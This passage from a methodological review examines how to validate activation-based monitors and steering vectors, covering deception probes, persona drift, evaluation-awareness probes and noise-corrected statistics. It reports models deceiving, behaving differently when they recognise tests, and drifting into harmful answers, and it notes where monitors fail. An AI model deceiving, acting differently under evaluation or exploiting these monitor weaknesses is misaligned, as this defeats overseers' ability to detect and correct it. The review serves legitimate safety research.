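A monitor's score for a prompt that forbids the trait depends on the baseline used to make the vector. Suppose that mentioning flattery adds a part m with squared length 3 to the activation, that asking for it adds r with squared length 1, and that forbidding it adds −r. If we subtract the activation without an instruction from the activation with the request, the vector is m + r. The prompt that asks for flattery then scores 2 and the prompt that forbids it scores 1, although the model probably flatters less under the second than with no prompt. If we subtract the activation with the opposite instruction instead, m cancels and the scores are 1 and −1. The opposite instruction is therefore the better baseline for a monitor, but the vector still contains the response to the request.

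*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) offers the most direct test for traits that appear without an instruction. One set of prompts told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to be honest or to deceive, either by fabricating facts or by omitting them. Another set only gave it an incentive to deceive, and a judge model sorted the answers. The cosines between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception were 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission over the tokens of the answers, but only 0.05 and 0.01 at the last token of the prompt.

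The best probe trained on instructed deception detected spontaneous deception with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for honest and deceptive answers) of 89%, against 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous deception. So a monitor derived from instructions can detect deception even when the model wasn't instructed to deceive. Jayabahu also cites earlier work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, in which such probes reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception. But the 89% comes from the best combination of token positions, and the transfer failed when the probe also had to classify the kind of deception. It then correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

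The readout position made an even larger difference. At the last token of the prompt, a probe trained on spontaneous deception itself was only 53% accurate. This suggests that the probe's higher accuracy at other positions did not come merely from recognising which scenarios tempt the model to lie, since that should have worked at the last prompt token too. But a monitor that scores the prompt before the model answers may miss this kind of deception entirely.

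Some traits are simpler to test with because the model shows them by default. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, both models scored high without steering on all nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness. A monitor that tracks behaviour should therefore score these traits high even without an instruction to show them. A model may also refuse to show a trait. When told to be evil, gpt-oss-20b refused, which left no positive examples for the subtraction, so the researchers had to take the vector from a fine-tuned variant.

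Fine-tuning can also produce a trait without an instruction. The fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned on unrelated data, because this comparison cancels the direction that fine-tuning produces in both models.

### Drift that nobody instructed

*The Assistant Axis* (January 2026) applies a direction made from role prompts to conversations that contain no role prompts. The researchers chose 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and a language model wrote five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge model labeled each answer as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. To represent the default assistant, the models also answered the questions with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". The axis runs from the average activation for the fully played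 roles to the average for these default answers, so a low score means that the model resembles the average of many characters rather than any particular one.

To study drift, the researchers tested three models in conversations of up to 15 turns, with three other models playing the users. There were 100 conversations for each of four subjects, and the tested models had no system prompt. Scores stayed in the assistant's usual range in conversations about coding or writing. They fell in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, for all three tested models and with every simulated user.

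These conversations pass part of the no-instruction check, because the activations moved without a role prompt. However, this experiment defines drift by the score, so it can't show that behaviour changed as well. The user's messages could also have acted as a role prompt. The researchers could predict 53% to 77% of the variance in the next answer's score from a numerical summary of the latest message alone, but only 10% of the variance in the score's change from the previous answer. Messages that lowered the score included requests for a particular literary voice and demands to describe what the model experiences, both of which implicitly ask the model to play a character.

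A second experiment did measure behaviour. It paired the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, recorded the score of each of the 2,750 answers, and followed each answer with one of 440 harmful questions. The score's correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52 in absolute value, so the score accounted for 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. Answers near the assistant's end of the axis very rarely preceded harmful ones. At the other end, the role mattered more than the distance. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon role produced harmful answers more often.

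Most of this correlation could come from differences between role prompts, so it doesn't pass the fixed-prompt check. The researchers could run that check on the same data by testing whether lower scores predict more harm among each role's ten scored answers.

In one conversation that comes closer, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the score dropped. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, the score returned to the assistant's range, although the original instruction was still in the input. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions, but it then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the samples.

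The strongest evidence that the axis matters for behaviour comes from an intervention, called activation capping. For an axis v of unit length and a minimum score τ, it replaces the activation h by

h + max(0, τ − h·v) · v.

If the minimum is 5, capping raises a score of 2 to 5 and leaves a score of 6 unchanged. In replays of conversations with simulated users in distress, the uncapped model encouraged isolation or endorsed suicidal thoughts, while the capped model directed the user towards other people. On prompts that use a persona to elicit harmful answers, capping reduced harm by nearly 60% without lowering ability test scores. That figure comes from the best of many settings, so it is probably somewhat too high.

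A stricter test of the monitor would use the model's answers to measure persona drift, then compare that drift with the monitor's score. *ContextEcho* (2026) did only the first step, measuring drift in the answers of 23 leading models during long coding sessions, with factual questions as a control. Some models drifted substantially, while answers to the control questions barely changed. *The Assistant Axis* had found only slight drift in coding conversations, but those were much shorter and involved other models.

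Measuring drift along a fixed direction also assumes that the direction means the same thing throughout a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model can represent a statement as factual at the start and as non-factual later, or the reverse. This mainly affected information relevant to the conversation. A researcher can check for it by scoring the same known examples early and late in the conversation.

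Fitting a new direction for each condition isn't a safe alternative. When Jayabahu refitted a truth probe for each of 14 system prompts, its AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same answers.

### Scoring a system prompt before the model answers

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes a tool for people who design their own chatbots. The user writes a system prompt, and a chart shows how empathetic, funny, toxic or sycophantic the chatbot is likely to be. The scores come from eight persona vectors, made in the usual way from answers by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The tool projects the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto each vector, before the model writes anything.

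For validation, Claude Haiku wrote 25 system prompts per trait, five for each strength level from 1 to 5. The requested level explained 73% to 90% of the variance in the scores for empathy, sociality, formality, humour and toxicity, about 56% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

This is the correlation in the top row of the table, and the validation passes none of the three checks. It compares the scores with the prompts' instructions, not with the answers the model gave under them. Claude Haiku also wrote the instructions for extracting the vectors, so the two sets of prompts probably have similar wording. Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the highest average R² on the same 25 prompts per trait, which also inflates the figures somewhat.

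Other observations in the paper suggest that the form of a prompt affects its score. Shorter prompts produced more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suspect that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but their formula uses only the last token.

The validation matters for how we interpret their user study. Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the scores for 11 of 15 traits, and were mostly higher than the scores for desirable traits such as honesty. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but the study compared the predictions only with the scores, so the scores could be wrong instead. One participant's experience does support the tool. They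 had asked for honesty, the chart showed that honesty wasn't a priority, and the chatbot then gave false information.

Participants who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards than those who didn't, at 5.60 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.042). They weren't more confident that they could predict unwanted behaviour, and their trust hadn't grown significantly more during the session. The difference in trust afterwards was the only significant result among ten comparisons, and ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. If the effect is real, it is a reason for caution, because the chart increased trust before anyone had tested the chart against the chatbot's behaviour.

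The missing test would need little new data, because the researchers saved every system prompt and conversation. A judge model could rate the traits in the chatbots' messages, and the researchers could compare these ratings with the scores. They should also have the judge rate what each prompt requests, and check whether the score still predicts behaviour after controlling for what the prompt requests.

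### Evaluation awareness: format or context

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A monitor for it would be useful because a model that recognises tests might behave better in them than elsewhere. But tests look different from ordinary requests, so a direction derived from prompts may track the format of tests instead of the model's awareness of being tested.

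*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the effect of evaluation from that of format in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A probe trained on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests seemed nearly perfect on similar material. But it classified 94.5% of the chat requests as evaluation when they were rewritten as benchmark questions, and none of the test items in conversational form. Rewriting the chat requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout rather than style.

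A second probe, trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, made the first error in only 7.2% of cases and recognised all the conversational test items. However, those items all came from one dataset that was also in the training material, so the probe may have learned to recognise that dataset. This weakens the evidence for a representation of purpose.

*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, September 2026) uses a direction extracted from pairs of prompts with the same format. Each of 204 prompts asks whether the model knows that it is being tested, and the two versions of each prompt differ only in the answer letter. The vector is the average difference in activations at the bracket after the letter. Both versions mention testing, so the effect of the mention cancels out. But in the paper's examples the positive answer is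 always "yes", so the vector may partly represent agreement. Computing the same difference for unrelated yes-or-no questions would show how much.

Singh and Chaudhary then scored prompts from another dataset, half from tests and half from ordinary use. They averaged the projection over all tokens and computed an AUROC for each layer. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.61 in Gemma 3 1B to 0.79 in Gemma 3 12B. With 100 prompts of each kind, an AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 if there is no real difference between them, so the best of 25 uninformative layers would reach about 0.58 by chance. The smallest model's result is barely above that, but the larger models' results are clearly higher.

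The sign varies more across layers than these peaks suggest. In Gemma 3 12B, the AUROC fell from 0.79 at one layer to 0.46 at the next. In Phi-3-Medium, it was as low as 0.22 at several layers, which is further from chance (0.5) than the model's highest value of 0.73, but on the wrong side. Someone who used those layers for monitoring would mistake tests for ordinary use.

These prompts don't instruct the model to be aware of anything, so the direction passes part of the no-instruction check. However, the AUROC measures how well the direction identifies prompts that come from a test, not whether the model treats them as tests. The two kinds of prompt may also differ in format, and Singh and Chaudhary's other results make it a serious possibility that the direction detects this difference. When they asked models to classify prompts and explain their choice, formatting and artificial-looking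 content made up at least 90% of the reasons in models below 5 billion parameters. In the largest models the share was 60% to 66%, and recognising a benchmark or reasoning about the purpose of the prompt made up about a third. These are the models' stated reasons, which may not match what the projection responds to.

The researchers also subtracted the vector while the models classified 200 prompts that the models had previously classified as tests with confidence. On average, 27% of the classifications changed, compared with 48% when a language model rewrote the prompts to look like ordinary use and 71% with both methods. A random vector would be a useful control, because the classifications of these prompts could only change away from "test".

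*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied Devbunova's four-way design to the models' own judgements in 32 runs. The best AUROC was 0.622, and several models that had seemed able to recognise tests fell to chance. Some rewrites pushed the models' answers below chance while probes on the activations still had AUROCs above 0.98. A monitor could therefore classify the prompt correctly without predicting much about what the model will do.

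### When detecting the request is enough

A monitor of requests can be useful if its users know what it monitors. In *The Assistant Axis*, prompts that assign a harmful persona led to harmful answers in 65% to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the harmful questions alone. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 harmful questions come with such a prompt, and that the model gives harmful answers 80% of the time with the prompt and 2% of the time without it. The model then gives 80 harmful answers with the prompt and 18 without. A monitor that perfectly recognised the persona prompts, and nothing else, would catch 80 of these 98 cases before the model began to answer.

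A platform for custom chatbots could use the scores from *Neural Transparency* in the same way, to flag system prompts that instruct the chatbot to be toxic or sycophantic. The chart would then need a label that describes the prompt, such as "this prompt contains instructions to flatter", rather than one that predicts the chatbot's behavior.

The main alternative to such a monitor is a classifier that reads the text of the prompt. A projection adds little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and it might catch a request that the text disguises. Researchers can test this with prompts alone, because it concerns only the requests. A monitor that detects requests for a persona will not catch the 18 harmful answers given without a persona prompt, however well it performs on prompts that contain one.

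## Planning, reading and reporting a comparison

Once a researcher has stored the activations, computing another cosine takes almost no effort, and some of several hundred cosines will be high. The main safeguard is to decide which cosines to compute before looking at any of them. For example, a researcher might want to know whether a steering vector for impoliteness captures what instructions to be impolite do inside a model.

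### The order of work

1. Write down the claim and the result that would count against it. Here the claim is that instructions to be impolite, in any wording, cause a shift that instructions for other traits don't. It fails if two wordings for impoliteness agree no better than instructions for different traits do. The researcher also sets the smallest trait part worth reporting, say 5% of a shift's squared length.
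2. Split the questions and wordings before extracting anything. The researcher puts 100 questions in set A, 100 in set B and 40 in a spare set. Of 20 pairs of instructions for and against impoliteness, ten go into the vector and ten serve only as tests.
3. Fix the layer, readout position and filters on the spare questions, preferably with another trait, as Heyman and Vandeputte did. All vectors should come from the same layer.
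4. Extract the shifts with two baselines (no instruction and the opposite instruction) and from at least two kinds of source material. Here the second material is a set of worked examples with rude or polite answers.
5. Compute every cell of the comparison, including those that should be low.
6. Run an intervention test at the layer and strength already fixed. The researcher adds the vector to runs without an instruction, then removes its direction while the model follows one of the ten test wordings.

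The design also needs control traits, for example ten traits with five pairs of instructions each. A language model can write these, as in *The Assistant Axis*. The same person or model should write the target and control instructions, in the same format. Otherwise a style found only in the impoliteness instructions would count as part of the trait.

If the readout position is the last token of the prompt, the model doesn't need to write answers for the extraction. With ten sets of rude examples and ten of polite ones, the whole design takes about 18,000 short runs.

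### Estimating the parts from inner products

In the additive model with orthogonal parts, the inner product of two shifts is the squared length of the parts they share. Suppose the researcher subtracts the activations without an instruction, takes one shift from set A and the other from set B, and gets these averages:

| Shift from a wording for impoliteness (set A), compared with the shift on set B from | Shared parts | Inner product |
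|---|---|---|
| the same wording | trait, general, wording | 6 |
| another wording for impoliteness | trait, general | 3 |
| an instruction for a control trait | general | 2 |

Subtraction then gives the size of each part:

- wording part: 6 − 3 = 3
- trait part: 3 − 2 = 1
- general instruction part: 2.

The trait accounts for a sixth of the shift's squared length, well above the 5% that the researcher set as the minimum.

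The two shifts have to come from different questions because of sampling noise. Let the true shifts be s and s′, and let the measured ones be s + e on set A and s′ + e′ on set B. Their inner product is

s·s′ + s·e′ + e·s′ + e·e′.

The errors e and e′ are independent and average zero over repeated draws of questions, so the last three terms average zero too. The squared length of one measured shift, however, is

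‖s‖² + 2s·e + ‖e‖²,

and its last term can't be negative. If the noise on one question has a squared length of 12, a true squared length of 6 comes out as 6.6 on average with 20 questions, and as 18 with one. Comparing two wordings on the same questions has a similar problem, because a question may deviate from the average in the same way under both.

Neuroscientists use the same method to measure how far apart two brain patterns are. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023) explain in *Statistical inference on representational geometries* that noise makes ordinary distance estimates too large. A cross-validated estimate instead measures the difference between the patterns in each of two independent parts of the data and takes the inner product of the two differences. If the patterns don't really differ, the estimates scatter around zero and some are negative. A researcher should keep the negative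 values, because replacing them with zero would raise the average. *Representational models* describes a related problem within a single scanning run, where activity estimates correlate because they are all measured relative to the same resting baseline.

The bias can be large in activations with thousands of dimensions. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) simulated two groups of 256 activations with 2,048 dimensions and measured the distance between their means, in standard deviations of a single dimension. The plain estimate was 5.00 when the true distance was 3.0. It was still 4.03 when the true distance was 0.5, because nearly all of that estimate was noise.

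Dividing the inner products in the table gives a cosine corrected for noise, here 3/6 = 0.5. An ordinary cosine is lower, and a reader can judge it only by knowing what two estimates of the same direction would reach. For a difference of means, Varshney approximates the expected cosine between two halves of the data as

1 / (1 + 4/κ), with κ = nρ²/d,

where n is the number of samples in each group, d the number of dimensions and ρ the distance just described. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 256 prompts per group, the formula gave 0.978 to 0.994 across six layers and was within 0.0008 of the measured values. Varshney calls this value a noise floor, while *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) calls its counterpart a reliability ceiling. Under either name, it belongs beside every reported cosine, together with n and d.

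The opposite-instruction baseline provides a second estimate of the trait part. Two vectors computed with this baseline from separate wordings each contain twice the trait part, so their inner product should be 4, and dividing by 4 gives 1 again. If the suppressing instructions had no effect on the trait, the inner product would be 1 and the estimate only 0.25. A mismatch between the two baselines' estimates can therefore show that the instructions aren't true opposites.

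### Where the subtraction goes wrong

The method depends on the parts being orthogonal. Suppose that most instructions move the model away from its default assistant character, and that impoliteness moves it further in that direction, so the trait and general parts have an inner product of 0.5. The three cells become 7, 4 and 2.5, and the estimated trait part is 1.5 instead of 1. If the control traits also move the model away from its default by the same amount, the last cell rises to 3 and the estimate returns to 1. Control traits should therefore be about as unusual for an assistant as the target trait.

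A control can also be too close to the target. Malice and impoliteness both involve hostility, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the vectors for "evil" and "impolite" developed in parallel during pretraining. If hostility makes up 0.4 of the trait part's squared length and the control shares all of it, the last cell rises to 2.4 and the estimate falls to 0.6. That estimate is correct for the part of malice that impoliteness doesn't share, but it understates the trait as a whole. Listing each control separately, as well as their average, makes such a case visible.

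The evidence on whether traits are independent is mixed. In *PERSONA*, changing the strength of a compassion vector hardly affected extraversion scores when the strength of the outgoingness vector was fixed. But *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) found correlated directions for some traits, such as agreeableness and openness. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar result by Bhandari and colleagues for the Big Five, the five broad dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. Forcing all the directions to be orthogonal is risky, because it made steering much less effective in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*.

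Shared key words cause the opposite error. If two wordings share a third of their wording part, for instance because both contain the word "rude", the middle cell is 4 and the estimated trait part doubles to 2. With the opposite-instruction baseline, the estimate would still be 1.5. Comparing instructions with worked examples that elicit the same trait without the key word would bring the estimate back to 1.

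### Wordings as the unit of sampling

The claim about impoliteness covers instructions in any wording, so its uncertainty depends mainly on how many wordings the researcher tried, not on how many questions.

Brain imaging has the same problem with stimuli. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017) point out in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* that a study may show that a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", but report in its title that the region responds more to nouns than to verbs. That conclusion requires an analysis that treats the words as a sample, and the usual analysis treats only the participants that way. When Westfall and colleagues treated the stimuli as a sample too, they found that the usual test statistics were 50% to 200% too high in most of the data sets they studied.

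In their simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, the correct analysis reduced the standardised effect by 17% for 16 participants and 64 stimuli, but by 67% for 64 participants and 16 stimuli. In a steering study, questions correspond to participants and wordings to stimuli, so adding questions while keeping the same few wordings increases the false confidence. The problem disappears if every participant sees different stimuli, so a researcher who can generate hundreds of wordings could use each one with only a few questions.

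Sampling several answers to each prompt doesn't help either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when models grade text, repeated runs of one prompt measure the randomness of sampling but keep the phrasing fixed.

Braun and colleagues remark that steering vectors from 5 to 30 samples vary so widely that any real differences between prompt types are lost. Vectors from 200 to 500 samples have an agreement above 0.99, which shows precision but not validity, because a vector that contained only wording would also stabilize as the sample grew. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's thesis, suggests using about 150 samples, since most vectors of that size have a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. But the 150 samples are among the 500, and this overlap alone would give a cosine of about √(150/500)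 ≈ 0.55 even if the individual differences had nothing in common. Comparing vectors from two disjoint halves of the samples is a better check because it avoids this overlap.

To estimate the uncertainty from wordings, the researcher can resample them without running the model again:

1. Draw ten wordings with replacement from the ten behind the vector, and ten from the test wordings. Resample the control traits in the same way.
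2. Recompute the three cells and the trait part.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting trait parts is the standard error.

The interval has to be for the trait part itself, because the cells of 3 and 2 in the example could both be clearly above zero without clearly differing from each other. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes failing to compare two effects directly.

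A researcher with only five wordings may want to compare each with the other four instead of splitting them. A resample will then often contain the same wording twice, and a wording's agreement with itself is 6, compared with 3 for two different wordings. On average, a fifth of the pairs would match a wording with itself, which would raise the middle cell to 3.6 and the trait part to 1.6. When Schütt and colleagues resample stimuli, they leave out pairs that match a stimulus with itself.

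They also warn against taking the interval directly from the resampled averages when the sample is small. If five values are all positive, every resampled average is positive too, so the result looks significant at any level. They recommend a t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in the standard error. With a trait part of 1, a standard error of 0.4 and five wordings, the t-test's 95% interval is −0.11 to 2.11. The normal approximation would give 0.22 to 1.78 and wrongly exclude zero.

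An interval of −0.11 to 2.11 doesn't show that the trait part is absent. Varshney recommends reporting "no detected movement" rather than "preservation" unless an equivalence test has ruled out differences above a margin set in advance. In the example, a margin of 5% of the squared length is 0.3, so the researcher could call the trait part negligible only if the whole interval lay below 0.3.

Generalising to new questions as well requires resampling both, but doing so naively counts the noise three times. If Var(W), Var(Q) and Var(WQ) are the variances from resampling wordings, questions and both, Schütt and colleagues' correction is approximately

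variance = 2[Var(W) + Var(Q)] − Var(WQ).

For example, if wordings contribute 4, questions 1 and noise 2, the true variance is 7. Resampling wordings alone gives 6, questions alone 3, and both 11. The corrected estimate is 2(6 + 3) − 11 = 7.

Prompt wording doesn't always matter much. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, wording alone contributed less than 0.5% of the variance in a set of safety ratings, although its interaction with the choice of judge model contributed another 12.4%. On MMLU, all the prompt terms together contributed 2.7%. These figures are for scores, not activations, but they are a good reason to run a small pilot study before adding more wordings. If wording accounts for little of the variance in the pilot, it may be more useful to add questions instead.

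### What each result permits

The table lists the strongest claim each pattern of results supports. "Clearly higher" means that the interval for the difference, computed with wordings as the unit, excludes zero.

| Result | Strongest claim |
|---|---|
| High agreement for the same wording on new questions, with no other cells reported | This instruction has a repeatable effect on the activations |
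| Another wording isn't clearly higher than the control traits | No trait part detected at this layer and position |
| Another wording is clearly higher than the controls, but only instructions were compared | Instructions for this trait share something specific, which may be key words |
| Same, but the agreement disappears with the opposite instruction as the baseline | The instructions share the mention of the trait, not a direction from less of it to more |
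| Instructions and worked examples agree clearly better for the same trait than for different traits | Both kinds of material cause a common shift that is specific to the trait |
| The vectors agree across materials, but adding them doesn't change behaviour | The direction indicates the trait, with no evidence that it controls behaviour |
| The vector steers well but hardly agrees with the prompt's shift | The vector can produce the behaviour, and most of the prompt's shift at this layer lies in other directions |
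| Removing the direction weakens a held-out wording's effect more than removing a control direction does | The prompt's effect depends partly on this direction |

The same reasoning gives a short list of questions for a published comparison:

- Do the vector and the prompt's shift share any wordings, questions, answers or stored baseline activations?
- How high is the same measure for an unrelated trait?
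- How many wordings are behind each average, and does the interval reflect that number?
- Did one model write both the extraction and the test instructions?
- Did the researchers choose the layer, strength and filters on other data?
- What cosine do two halves of the same data give?
- Did the vector change behaviour without an instruction, and did it do more than an unrelated vector of equal length?

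For example, Heyman and Vandeputte's test of how closely steering imitates prompting doesn't meet two of these. It almost certainly reused its training instructions, and its reference values include none for an unrelated trait. At most, it shows that the fitted model closely reproduces the effect of those instructions on new questions.
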